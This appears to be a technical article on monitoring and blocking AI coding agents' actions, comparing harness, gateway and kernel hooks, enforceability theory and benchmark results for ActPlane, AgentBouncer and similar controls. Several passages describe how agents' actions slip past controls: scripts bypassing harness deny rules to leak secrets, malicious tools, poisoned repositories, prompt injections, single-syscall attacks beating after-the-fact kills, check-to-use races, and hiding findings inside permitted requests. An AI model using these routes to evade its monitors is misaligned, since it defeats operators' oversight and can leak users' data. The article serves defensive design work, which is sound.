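# Monitoring and blocking the actions of software agents: one sensing layer or two

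## What happens between an agent's request and its effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks each step of a task, such as a search, a file edit, an e-mail or a shell command, and other software carries it out. Because the model picks the steps while the program runs, nobody can list them beforehand by reading the code, so operators add controls that work at run time. Monitoring records what the agent does, and enforcement stops what it is not allowed to do. Both depend on hooks, which are points in the machine where software detects that an action is under way, such as a callback that runs before each tool call or a check inside the operating system's kernel. The hooks that a control relies on make up its sensing layer.

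A designer can use one sensing layer for both monitoring and blocking or build one for each. The choice bears on whether operators are right to assume, as they tend to, that an action logged as blocked did not happen. Following a single action from the model's request to its effect shows how the log could differ from what happened.

### One script and one secrets file

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files that 64 software projects write for their coding agents. One of the rules they list as representative is "Data read from .env must not reach the network." A `.env` file is a plain text file where a project keeps its passwords and access keys.

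Suppose an agent wrote a script, `sync.py`, an hour ago and is now about to run it. The script opens `.env` and then connects to an outside server. This isn't necessarily malicious, because the script may need a database password for one purpose and the network for another.

The model first produces a structured text request that names a tool (the shell) and an argument (`python sync.py`). The request goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent loop, passes on tool calls and returns the results. A harness can check a call before passing it on. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, evaluates deny rules, then rules that prompt the user, then allow rules, and it also runs the operator's own checking programs before each call. To protect the secrets file, an operator would add a deny rule for reading `.env`. According to Anthropic's documentation, that rule covers the agent's built-in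 file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. The rule does not match `python sync.py` because the command does not mention `.env`.

The harness then starts a shell, the shell starts the Python interpreter, and the interpreter loads the script. After that, the harness mostly waits for output. The new process has the rights of the user's account. Anthropic warns that a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere that account can.

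A process cannot access the disk or the network directly. It uses system calls to have the kernel start a program, open a file or connect to an address. A hook at this level catches the call whichever program makes it. When data sent over the network reaches the remote server, the server stores it, which changes the state of a machine that belongs to someone else.

For this run, the harness log and a trace of kernel events would hold roughly the following.

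| What happens | Harness log | Kernel trace |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes `sync.py` | A file-write call with the script's text | A process writes to a file |
| The model asks to run it | A shell call, `python sync.py` | Encrypted traffic with the model's provider |
| The script starts | Nothing further | New processes, each with its parent |
| The script reads the secrets | Nothing | The Python process opens and reads `.env` |
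| The script sends data | Nothing | The same process connects to an outside address and writes to the connection |
| The server stores the data | Nothing | Nothing |
| The script ends | Success, with any printed output | The process exits |

No single line in either column is a violation by itself. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe the same split for an agent that a malicious web page has tricked into planting a backdoor. An application-level monitor might show a successful "execute script" call, while a system monitor might show a shell process writing to a file. The paper calls this difference between the two views the semantic gap. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) notes that kernel events carry neither the user's original request nor the session's context. Kernel events are also numerous. In one AgentSight test, a hidden prompt made an agent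 send `/etc/passwd`, which lists a machine's user accounts, to a collection server. The monitor captured 521 events and merged them into 37 before a second language model classified the trace as an attack.

The rule about `.env` is also difficult to enforce because it concerns a sequence of actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of a database read followed by an external e-mail. The agent may have permission for each step, but together they may leak data, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal the leak. So a check made when the agent opens a connection needs a record of the earlier read.

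ActPlane, the control that Zheng and colleagues built for coding agents, uses the kernel to track where information from a file may have gone. A process that reads `.env` acquires a label, which spreads to the files that the process writes and on to the processes that read them. When a process with the label tries to connect to an outside address, the kernel blocks the connection. The label means only that information from the file may have reached the process, so the kernel would also block a script that takes a port number from `.env` and then tries to download a harmless package.

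### Verdicts, and the time they have

A policy decision point evaluates a rule and returns a verdict: allow, deny, hold (until a person or another check has answered) or notify (let the action run, with a warning). A policy enforcement point sits on the action's path and carries out the verdict. The two can be in the same few lines of code or on separate machines. The enforcement point's position limits which rules it can apply. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an e-mail call in which a wrapper around the mail tool reliably gets the recipient's address but has no access to the earlier step that supplied it.

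An inline hook sits in the action's path, so the action waits for its verdict, while an out-of-band monitor reads a copy of the events as the action proceeds. ActPlane combines elements of both. Its "block" uses Linux's security module hooks to refuse a system call before it runs. Its "kill" uses tracepoints, which are observation points in the kernel, to end the process after the operation. Many systems also offer an audit mode, which records rule matches without blocking anything.

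The latest point at which an action can be blocked depends on its effect, meaning the externally visible change rather than the request for it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, holds that an effect executes at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer take it back by itself. Email reaches this point when the mail system has the message, and a payment reaches it when the request that captures the payment has been sent. For `sync.py`, the commit point is the first write that sends any of the file's contents over the connection. Killing the script just after it connects may therefore still protect the secrets, but only if it happens before that write.

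When a check happens early, the facts behind its verdict can change before the action happens. For example, a user might read `sync.py` and approve it, and another process might then rewrite the script before the interpreter loads it, so the program that runs is not the one the user approved. Security engineers call this interval between check and action the check-to-use gap, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). Claude Code narrows the gap for its own file tools by confirming, when a tool opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved. ActPlane's "block" decides within the system call itself, which its designers say leaves no gap. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) handles longer jobs by checking at the end. The service that admits effects rejects any proposal whose relevant facts have changed since the work began, and the worker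 has to start again from the current state.

The control itself can also crash or lose contact with the service that makes its decisions. It fails open if actions then go through and fails closed if they stop. In a comparison of agent frameworks, *Airlock* (2026) notes that CrewAI has a hook before each tool call and that at least some errors in the hook fail open. The design in *Authority at Commit Time* fails closed, pausing all effects when its deciding service is unavailable. If an out-of-band monitor crashes, the agent keeps working and the record has a gap, unless something else detects the failure and halts the agent.

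### The reference monitor

Engineers had a standard for such checks long before there were agents. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force examined how to secure computers shared by people with different clearances, some of whom could write and run their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that one of these users might be hostile and described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of access. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

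Anderson's example of a system that fails these requirements was the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs reached devices by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to test exhaustively.

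The `.env` script gets past the harness in much the same way, because the deny rule applies to the agent's file tool and the script reads the file outside that tool. The harness lacks complete mediation, the condition that every path to a protected effect passes through the check. Kernel hooks come closer, but they can still miss effects. ActPlane checks every event that reaches a hook it has configured. In a test on 361 workplace and assistant tasks, it missed some harmful actions because the change, such as a database write, took place inside a service container where it had no hook. Khan, who built an external gate for agent effects, treats complete mediation as a contract with whoever installs the gate, under which the guarantees hold only if every path with side effects goes through it.

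Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions, including working hardware, physical protection and positive identification of every user. Agents make the last assumption harder to meet, because an agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it. That person is allowed to read `.env` and use the network, so a check of the person's rights alone would not block `sync.py`.

None of the three requirements is about keeping records. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) puts "security surveillance" under separate headings from the security kernel, the software part of the checking mechanism. Later descriptions of the reference monitor include an audit trail that records attempts at access, whether or not they succeed. Whether the mechanism that checks access should also record it is therefore an old design question.

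### Three arrangements

The simplest design uses one hook to both record and block actions. ActPlane comes close to this. Its kernel engine matches the event, refuses the connection and emits the identifier of the rule. The software outside the kernel only turns that match into a readable message and does not check for violations again. For `sync.py`, the refused connection and the line in the record therefore come from the same match. The weakness of this design is that an event the hook misses is neither blocked nor recorded.

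Designers can also use separate hooks under one shared policy. A hook in the harness might log the tool call while a sandbox (a barrier that the operating system puts around a process) refuses the connection, both under the same rule. Claude Code shares its web rules between two hooks, both of which enforce them, but the hooks can apply a rule to different sets of actions. A rule that allows or denies a named domain for the agent's page-fetching tool also adds the domain to the sandbox's list. A rule that names only the tool covers every address the tool might fetch but doesn't change the sandbox's list. If an operator uses this shorter rule to allow all fetching, a sandboxed `curl` command to an unlisted host still raises a prompt.

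The remaining arrangement runs an independent monitor alongside an enforcer. AgentSight is such a monitor and does not block actions. It collects kernel events and decrypted traffic between the agent and its model, then links them by process ancestry, matching arguments such as file names, and timing within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. If it ran alongside a harness that enforces permission rules, it could record the read of `.env` and the connection, neither of which passed through the harness. The operator would then have two records of the same run and would have to work out which was wrong wherever they differed.

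The record of an action and its effect can differ even without an attacker. Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, an action running in parallel with the one awaiting approval could go ahead during the pause. If the operator then clicks "reject", the record shows a rejection, though the parallel action, such as sending an e-mail, may already have started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) documents a milder error in the other direction. When a user pressed Stop, the harness closed an open approval request and reported the action to the model as "denied", though nobody had refused it. The question for each of the three arrangements is under what conditions the record of a run like that of `sync.py` can differ from what happened to the data.

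## Sorting rules into those that can be blocked and those that can only be measured

To measure compliance, an operator needs a record of what happened, which can arrive late. Blocking a violation requires a verdict before the action takes effect, based only on what has happened so far, and control over the next step. For some rules, no choice of hooks can meet these requirements, even if the sensing layer catches every event in the run of `sync.py`. It makes sense to sort the rules before choosing the hooks.

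### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of the simplest enforcer, a monitor that follows a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision on the steps so far and the step about to happen, but not on later steps or on what the same program might do on another run.

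Schneider derived three conditions from this. The monitor must be able to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with others. It must stop a run as soon as the run is unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it takes them. And it must reach every rejection after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which computer scientists paraphrase as "nothing bad happens". Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite prefix, an opening stretch of the run that no continuation can repair. If P is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, then

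σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ.

One of Schneider's examples, which is close to the `.env` rule, forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The "file read" state has no permitted transition for a send, so the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send a message.

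The `.env` rule is harder because it concerns data and not just the order of events. Suppose `sync.py` sends the number 5432 to an outside server, and `.env` lists 5432 as the database port. The script may have copied the number from the file, or a programmer may have typed it into the script. One way to find out is to change the file and rerun the script, but the monitor cannot compare runs. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this class can enforce a rule that forbids information flow and nothing else. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees no information flow, as ActPlane does with its labels.

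A stricter rule is always available, because a monitor that enforces a safety property still enforces it after forbidding more runs. In the extreme case, the monitor forbids every action and the agent complies by doing nothing. Judging a control therefore requires knowing which harmless actions it stops, as well as whether it enforces the rule.

Halting an agent also cannot make it act. Schneider describes a monitor for a seller that permits only delivery once a customer has paid, but the seller can still stop working and never deliver. Similarly, an operator who wants an agent to answer every complaint cannot enforce this by blocking the agent at any step, because the answer might still come later. The operator can, however, count unanswered complaints.

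### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. These monitors can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

A rule might allow an agent to charge a customer's card only together with a shipping order. A charge alone is unacceptable, but a later shipping order would make it acceptable. A monitor that can only halt has to end the run at the charge. An edit automaton can hold the charge until the shipping order arrives, then release both. If no order arrives, the card company never receives the charge.

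Suppressing an action works poorly when the program needs the action's result to continue. An agent that charges a card usually waits for a receipt, and a suppressed charge produces none. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) object in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that it is unclear how an edit automaton and a running system would interact in general. They point to a later model, the mandatory-result automaton, which receives requests from the program and returns outputs to it. A harness has roughly this position between a model and its tools, so a "hold" verdict is more practical there than the original theory might suggest. A monitor that inserts actions also needs the credentials to perform them, for example to issue a refund.

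### Actions a monitor can observe but not control

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program stops the count, so the monitor can enforce the rule.

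Basin and colleagues turned this into a general theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. The monitor terminates the system before a controllable action can break a rule, but it can only detect violations caused by the other actions.

Their example has two rules. The first is that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure. The second is that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, provided the system keeps running. Failures and clock ticks are only observable, while logins are controllable. The monitor can therefore enforce the login rule by noting the failure, counting the ticks and refusing any login that comes too early.

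The delivery rule cannot be enforced by blocking. A request followed by three ticks still complies, and a fourth tick without a delivery breaks the rule, but the monitor cannot block a tick. Halting the system after the third tick would prevent the violation, but it would also end runs in which the delivery was about to arrive on time. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that it prevents runs that break the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs alone. A monitor can meet both requirements only if every violation becomes definite at an action it can control.

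A monitor can still report every late delivery. Basin and colleagues call detection the simpler problem because the monitor only has to find violations and report them. They also show that an algorithm can do part of the sorting. Given a list of controllable actions, it can decide whether a rule written as a regular language or in a common temporal logic is enforceable, though this can take a great deal of computation when the rule contains time limits.

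*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) applies the distinction to the Linux kernel. Security module hooks make an event controllable, while tracepoints and kprobes (probes that can attach to any kernel routine) make it only observable. BPFENCE, Galletta's policy compiler, records which kind of hook supplies each event and rejects any rule that tries to block an event that is only observable. Without this check, an operator could write "block" rules that only produce alerts.

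Terminating a process after an event, as ActPlane's "kill" does, is a borderline case. Zheng and colleagues use it in a rule against committing untested code, triggered when the `git commit` program starts. The rule prevents the commit if the kill happens before Git has written it. If the trigger were a file deletion, the kill would come too late to save the file.

### Fields the monitor does not receive

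A monitor may control an action and still lack the information to judge it. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, describe this with an observation function, obs, which maps each event to the attributes that the monitor receives. A rule, treated as a set B of acceptable runs, is observable if

obs(τ₁) = obs(τ₂) ⇒ (τ₁ ∈ B ⇔ τ₂ ∈ B)

for all runs τ₁ and τ₂. In words, two runs that look the same to the monitor must be either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

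Enforcement requires this because a monitor's decisions depend only on the data it receives. Suppose a rule permits one run and forbids another, and the monitor receives identical data from both. It must let the permitted run through untouched, so it also lets the forbidden run through. David and colleagues state that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets both this condition and the finite-prefix condition. They present the result as a schema, so anyone who applies it to a particular monitor has to prove both directions of this equivalence for that monitor.

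The running example is an agent that a security firm sends to test a client's website. It may contact hosts under `example.com`, use only the HTTP methods GET and HEAD (which are meant to fetch data without changing it), make at most 10,000 requests, and report only to the operator's dashboard. A kernel hook receives the destination address and port, so it can help keep the agent to its permitted targets. But encryption hides the HTTP method from the kernel hook, so enforcing the rule about methods requires a hook that acts before encryption, such as a wrapper around the tool or a proxy. Enforcing the request limit requires a counter that persists across events.

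The reporting rule is weaker than it looks because the monitor checks where each declared flow of data is going, and so relies on the tool layer to label an outgoing message as a vulnerability report. If the agent hides its findings in the body of a permitted request, the monitor receives the same fields as it would for an innocent one. David and colleagues exclude message contents, timing patterns and intent from their guarantee. This kind of rule also misses gradual drift within permitted actions, because each event passes the check.

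Inspecting a tool before it runs does not close the gap either. David and colleagues show that, for tools written in a general-purpose language, no procedure can always decide whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. An analyser can still reject every suspicious script, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

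Measurement also depends on observed fields, but there is more time to collect them. An auditor can compare the agent's record with the web server's log the next day and find the POST that the kernel hook could not identify. An inline check can use only what is available while the action waits. An operator can therefore usually measure compliance with more rules than the same hooks can enforce.

### Deciding which rules to block

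The theory gives necessary conditions for blocking, and a designer still has to decide whether a block is worth having. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for this choice. A rule is a strong candidate for enforcement at run time when the event is observable before it happens, the rule is definite enough to decide, the operation can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. Koch scores rules on six criteria:

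- whether the harm has to be prevented before execution
- whether software can observe the relevant state before the action
- whether the rule is crisp
- how much social or ethical judgement it needs
- how hard a mistake is to undo
- whether the resulting evidence is clear

Koch applies the rubric to a purchasing agent. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" scores high, because software can compare the vendor's identifier with a list before it creates the order. A rule that a person must approve purchases above 5,000 euros also scores high. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and contestable scores low, and Koch assigns it to ranking design, periodic audits and human review. The requirement that every change be attributable and replayable falls in between, because the logging must happen during the run and the review happens afterwards.

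Koch calls the criteria heuristics and leaves testing them on deployed agents to future work. The rubric also mixes whether a block is possible with whether it is desirable. For example, the difficulty of reversing a payment is a good reason to want a block, but it doesn't make one easier to build. None of the six criteria covers control over the action. A delivery deadline could score well on most of them because it is crisp, visible in advance and harmful to miss, yet a monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. A designer would do well to apply the test of Basin and colleagues before the rubric.

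### How many real rules fall on each side

Zheng and colleagues split 84 instruction files for coding agents, taken from 64 projects in a snapshot of 23 May 2026, into 2,116 statements. They counted 1,361 of these as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The rest described the project. They then put each policy in the first of four groups that fitted it.

| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example from the study |
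|---|---|---|
| A judgement of reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| A history of several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The last two groups hold 607 policies, or 45% of the total, which Zheng and colleagues call enforceable by the operating system. That label depends on which hooks they considered. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, so it leaves the 38% to other tools. A harness hook receives the text when the agent uses the built-in file-writing tool, so it could block some of those violations, but it would miss files that a script writes.

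Only 26% of the 1,127 policies in the last three groups spell out every command and path a machine would need to apply them. Most of the others depend on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and some depend on what the user asked for in the current task. Of the policies that need a history, 95% lack at least one such detail.

Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, translate all 607 policies into ActPlane's rule language. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Although the policies had been selected as enforceable, 66% of the clauses in the resulting rules only notify, which lets the action go ahead. Another 29% block and 5% kill. These are not shares of policies, because one policy can produce several clauses.

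The high share of notifications partly reflects how people write instructions. ActPlane's designers intend "block" and "kill" for prohibitions and "notify" for instructions to do something, and a monitor that can only stop actions cannot make an agent carry out an instruction. But some rules could technically use either kind of verdict. Two of the rules that Zheng and colleagues print forbid a commit unless a certain program has run since the last change to certain files. The rule about tests kills the commit, while the rule about regenerating code from a GraphQL schema (a file that describes a web interface for programs) only sends a notice.

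These figures rest mostly on the judgement of language models. Model-based agents extracted and labelled the statements, a script confirmed that the extracts matched the files word for word, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the result. Human annotators reviewed 100 statements, under 5% of the set, and confirmed the labels. If that sample mirrored the whole, only about ten of the statements were policies that need a history. People also reviewed 100 of the translations. The selection of repositories favoured AI-agent projects created after 2025, so the rough proportions are useful, but a hospital or a bank might have quite different ones.

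### Five rules, sorted

The four examples in the table and the `.env` rule show how the tests work together.

| Rule | What the check has to know | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain your reasoning before changes | Whether the text really explains the change | Measure |
| Prefer `const` over `let` | The code, and whether the variable changes later | Measure, with an optional check before release |
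| Never push to main directly | The command and the branch it will update | Block |
| Run the full test suite before committing | Which tests ran, their result, and any edits since | Block the commit |
| Data from `.env` must not reach the network | Every route from the file to a connection | Block a stricter rule |

A harness could refuse any edit with no text before it, but the agent would satisfy that check with a meaningless sentence. Reviewing a sample of explanations afterwards is more informative, and the delay does little harm. The rule about `const` and `let`, two ways of declaring a variable in JavaScript, is a preference with legitimate exceptions. A linter, a program that checks code for style and common errors, can report departures from it for the agent to correct later.

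A hook that receives only the command line cannot reliably block pushes to the main branch, even though each push is a single event under the agent's control. A plain `git push` does not name a branch, so Git works out the destination from its configuration and the branch the user is on. The same command can therefore break the rule in one run and not in another. The check has to look up the destination branch or run on the server that receives the push.

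For the test rule, the monitor can block a commit but cannot make the agent run the tests, unless the harness inserts the test run itself. Zheng and colleagues' version of the rule, for a Go project, requires a successful `go test` between the last edit to a Go file and the commit. The condition does not mention the whole suite, so testing a single package would seem to satisfy it. The log would then show a permitted commit and a satisfied rule, even though the agent had broken the project's written instruction.

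With `.env`, the operator can block violations of the stricter rule that ActPlane's labels express. The project's own rule is about the data itself and can only be measured, for instance by searching captured traffic for the secrets. A refused connection shows that a process with the label tried to reach the network. Counting each refusal as an attempted leak would overstate the number of attempted leaks, because some of those processes would have sent nothing from the file.

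## Choosing where actions are seen and stopped

A monitor that could in theory block every violation of a rule still needs a hook in the right place to do so. For `sync.py`, an operator could put hooks at five places between the model's request and the outside server. These hooks differ in what information they receive, whether they can still stop the action, and which actions bypass them.

### Five places for a hook

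A guard beside the model checks the prompt, the model's reply or both, usually with a second language model. It can compare a proposed step with the user's request and reject a tool call before it runs. But for `sync.py`, the proposed step is only the text `python sync.py`, so unless the conversation also contains the script, the guard's verdict is a guess about what the script will do.

A harness hook receives the tool's name and arguments as separate fields, so it can apply exact rules with little computation. It can also hold the call until a person approves it. However, it does not detect what happens inside the tool, as with `sync.py`.

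A tool adapter wraps one tool, while a gateway is a shared point that requests from many tools pass through. An e-mail adapter receives the recipient, subject and body. A web gateway that can decrypt traffic receives the address, method and contents of each request. Both can refuse a request before it leaves, but a program can bypass them by reaching the same mail server or website by another route, so the operator also has to close those routes.

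A hook in the operating system's kernel also detects the operations a tool performs as it runs, and some kinds of hook can block an operation before it happens. But kernel events contain no information about the purpose of the task.

The service that receives the request can refuse it at the last moment, whatever route it took. It also has details that earlier hooks may lack, such as which branch a `git push` would update. It cannot prevent local damage, such as a deleted file. Blocking at the service also requires the operator to control it, and in the `sync.py` example the outside server belongs to someone else, possibly an attacker.

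| Placement | What reaches it | When it can stop the action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The user's request, the conversation and the proposed call | Before the tool starts | What scripts and tools do once they run |
| Harness hook | The tool's name and arguments | Before the tool starts | Reads, writes and connections inside the tool |
| Tool adapter or gateway | The fields of each request that passes through it | Before the request leaves | Requests that take another route, and where their contents came from |
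| Kernel | Processes, files and connections on one machine | Before the operation, if the hook can refuse | The task's purpose, encrypted contents and changes inside remote services |
| Receiving service | The final request and the account behind it | Before it commits the change | Local effects, and the steps that led to the request |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two graphs that a check on a tool call should combine. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user through the agent to the tool. The other records where content came from and where it can flow. If an agent e-mails a report to an address that it found on a web page, the user may have authorised it to send e-mail, but the web page had no authority to set the recipient. The harness is a better place for this check than the mail service because it holds the conversation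 in which the address first appeared, though it is the worse place for `sync.py`.

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, ran controls at several of these places against the same attacks. They took 85 attack goals, such as deleting a system file or sending a configuration file to an outside server, and delivered each in four ways:

- an instruction added to the task
- a tool that does its advertised job and something harmful as well
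- a script planted on the machine, which the task tells the agent to run
- a repository whose code launches the attack when the agent runs the tests or imports the project

This made 340 attacks on a coding agent that was also trying to fix real bugs from GitHub projects.

Two of the controls used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for labeling text as safe or unsafe. One ran it once, on the opening prompt, and the other ran it on every tool call. Drift compares each tool call with a plan generated by a language model at the start, and AgentSpec applies hand-written rules to each call. AgentSentinel monitors system events and kills the process when a language model classifies an event as unsafe. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built, holds the system call until there is a verdict.

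| Control | Where it acts | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | Beside the model | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | At the tool call | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSpec | At the tool call | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | At the tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | After the system event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
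| AgentBouncer | Before the system call | 10.6% | 72.9% |

Two of the controls at the tool call were less useful than their results in the third column suggest, because they also blocked many harmless calls. AgentSpec stopped most of the attacks in planted scripts and poisoned repositories because one of its rules blocks any use of Python. Its rules also made about a quarter of ordinary tool calls fail. Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmless tool calls, which left the agent almost unable to work.

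The comparison does not isolate the effect of placement, because the controls also differ in method. Joos and Pradel also designed both the attacks and the system that did best. The result for malicious tools is still informative. Drift and the check on the opening prompt let all of these attacks through, and a better model in either place would have had the same difficulty, because a call to a malicious tool looked the same as a call to a legitimate tool with the same description.

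### Hooks that report and hooks that refuse

On Linux, engineers often build kernel hooks with eBPF, which lets them load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first verifies each program and rejects it unless it can establish, for example, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid (Cui, Gu and colleagues, *Agent-Warden*, 2026). What an accepted program can do depends on where the operator attaches it.

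A program attached to a tracepoint receives a description of an event, and the kernel carries on with the operation whatever the program returns. The program can write a log entry or send a signal that ends the process, but it cannot refuse the operation. At a Linux Security Module (LSM) hook, the kernel calls the attached program before performing a sensitive operation and waits for the result. If the program returns an error, the kernel abandons the operation and passes the error to the process that requested it, usually as "permission denied".

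AgentSentinel acts after the event, which can be too late to prevent damage. In Joos and Pradel's results, it killed the process in 24 of the 340 attacks only after the full damage had happened. In another 37, the attack had a partial effect, such as an outgoing request that reached the attacker with its contents cut short. One malicious tool, `validate_patch`, checked the agent's patch as advertised and then deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion as harmful, but a deletion takes a single system call, so the file was gone before AgentSentinel killed the process. An attacker who knew about the delay could divide a larger attack into steps that each take a single system call.

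Checks made before an operation have also had timing problems. Early tools wrapped system calls at the point where a program enters the kernel. The wrapper copied a call's arguments from the program's memory, checked them and let the call continue. The kernel then read the arguments again, and another thread of the same program could change a file path between the two reads. Another process could also redirect a link on the disk so that the same path led to a different file. In both cases, the kernel could open a file that the wrapper had not approved.

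Hooks deeper in the kernel avoid this because they run after the kernel has copied the arguments and found the actual file, so the check applies to the same object as the operation. A single hook at the point of opening can also cover every system call that can open a file, whereas a wrapper needs a separate check for each.

This closes the check-to-use gap only for the operation that the hook covers. A hook that allows a program to open a file does not prevent someone from changing the contents before the program reads them. The gap can also reopen when a check needs more than the kernel can compute. AgentBouncer's verdicts come partly from a language model, so it uses a Linux facility called seccomp to pause system calls and pass them to an ordinary process outside the kernel. Any such design must prevent the caller from changing the arguments while the call is paused. One way is for the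 supervising process to open the file itself and pass the open file to the caller.

### How ActPlane follows data

ActPlane makes its decisions inside the kernel, so it has to reduce each rule to something that a small eBPF program can evaluate quickly. Every process, file and network endpoint that it tracks carries a set of labels. A rule's author declares the sources, for instance that `.env` carries the label "secret", and the labels then spread with each operation. If L(p) is the set of labels on process p and L(f) the set on file f, the updates are

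p reads f: L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f)

p writes f: L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p)

A new process inherits its parent's labels. ActPlane stores each set of labels as a string of 64 bits, so joining two sets takes one machine operation, and the kernel doesn't have to search a log of past events.

Suppose the agent copies `.env` to `notes.txt` and a second script later uploads `notes.txt`. The label reaches the second script through the copy, so the rule applies when that script tries to connect. A harness rule that looks for `.env` in the upload command would find nothing.

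The order of operations can matter, though. The rule language that Zheng and colleagues publish has network operations for connecting and receiving, but not for sending. If `sync.py` opened its connection before reading `.env` and then sent the contents over that connection, a rule that checks only new connections would seem to miss the leak. The operator would need another rule, such as one that keeps the script from reading `.env`.

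Labels accumulate because ActPlane never removes them automatically. Over a long session, more files and processes carry the "secret" label, and the rule blocks more harmless connections. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels. This needs care because a process that could drop the label at will could also leak the file. In their design, only a rule's author may clear its labels, and an agent cannot clear the safety labels it inherits.

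The same separation applies to writing rules. A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and its subagents, but a checker in the kernel rejects any attempt to weaken inherited rules. This lets the agent fill in project details, such as the command that runs the tests, without giving it control over the operator's prohibitions.

ActPlane can stop an action in two ways, which suit different situations. A "block" uses an LSM hook and leaves the process running, so the agent can try something permitted, such as writing to the correct directory. A "kill" uses a tracepoint and ends the process after the operation, which keeps a compromised program from trying another channel.

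An agent can also avoid a rule that names a command by using a different program that does the same work. If the rule forbids `git commit` under certain conditions, ActPlane still receives the other program's file and network operations, but the rule doesn't match them. A rule about the protected files or addresses would be harder to avoid.

### ActPlane's test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a control still works when the forbidden action happens indirectly. They sampled 38 of the 607 enforceable rules from their study of 64 projects. Of the 38 rules, 20 concern a single event and 18 concern a history of events. For each rule, a coding agent wrote five traces, which are scripted stretches of agent work in a real repository. The coding agent had no access to ActPlane's rule language or to the controls under test.

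Two of the five traces comply with the rule, and one of those resembles a violation. The other three break it through a direct tool call, a script that the agent writes and runs later, or a step hidden in a supporting file that looks harmless from outside. The experiment therefore had 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. After replaying each trace, the researchers let the tested agent continue for up to five more tool calls, and a language model judged whether the outcome was correct.

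The evaluation compared ActPlane with three controls that act on prompts or tool calls: a language model that allows or blocks each call, a filter that matches text patterns in the calls, and FIDES, which tracks information flow between tools. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations, so that the agent received only a generic error.

| Control | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
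|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A control that never intervened would have scored 40% on this measure, because 76 of the 190 traces contain no violation. The three controls above the kernel did only slightly better than that. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the other three detected 34% to 40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations and on compliant traces, but the three controls above the kernel detected almost no hidden violations, in which the forbidden action happens inside a subprocess.

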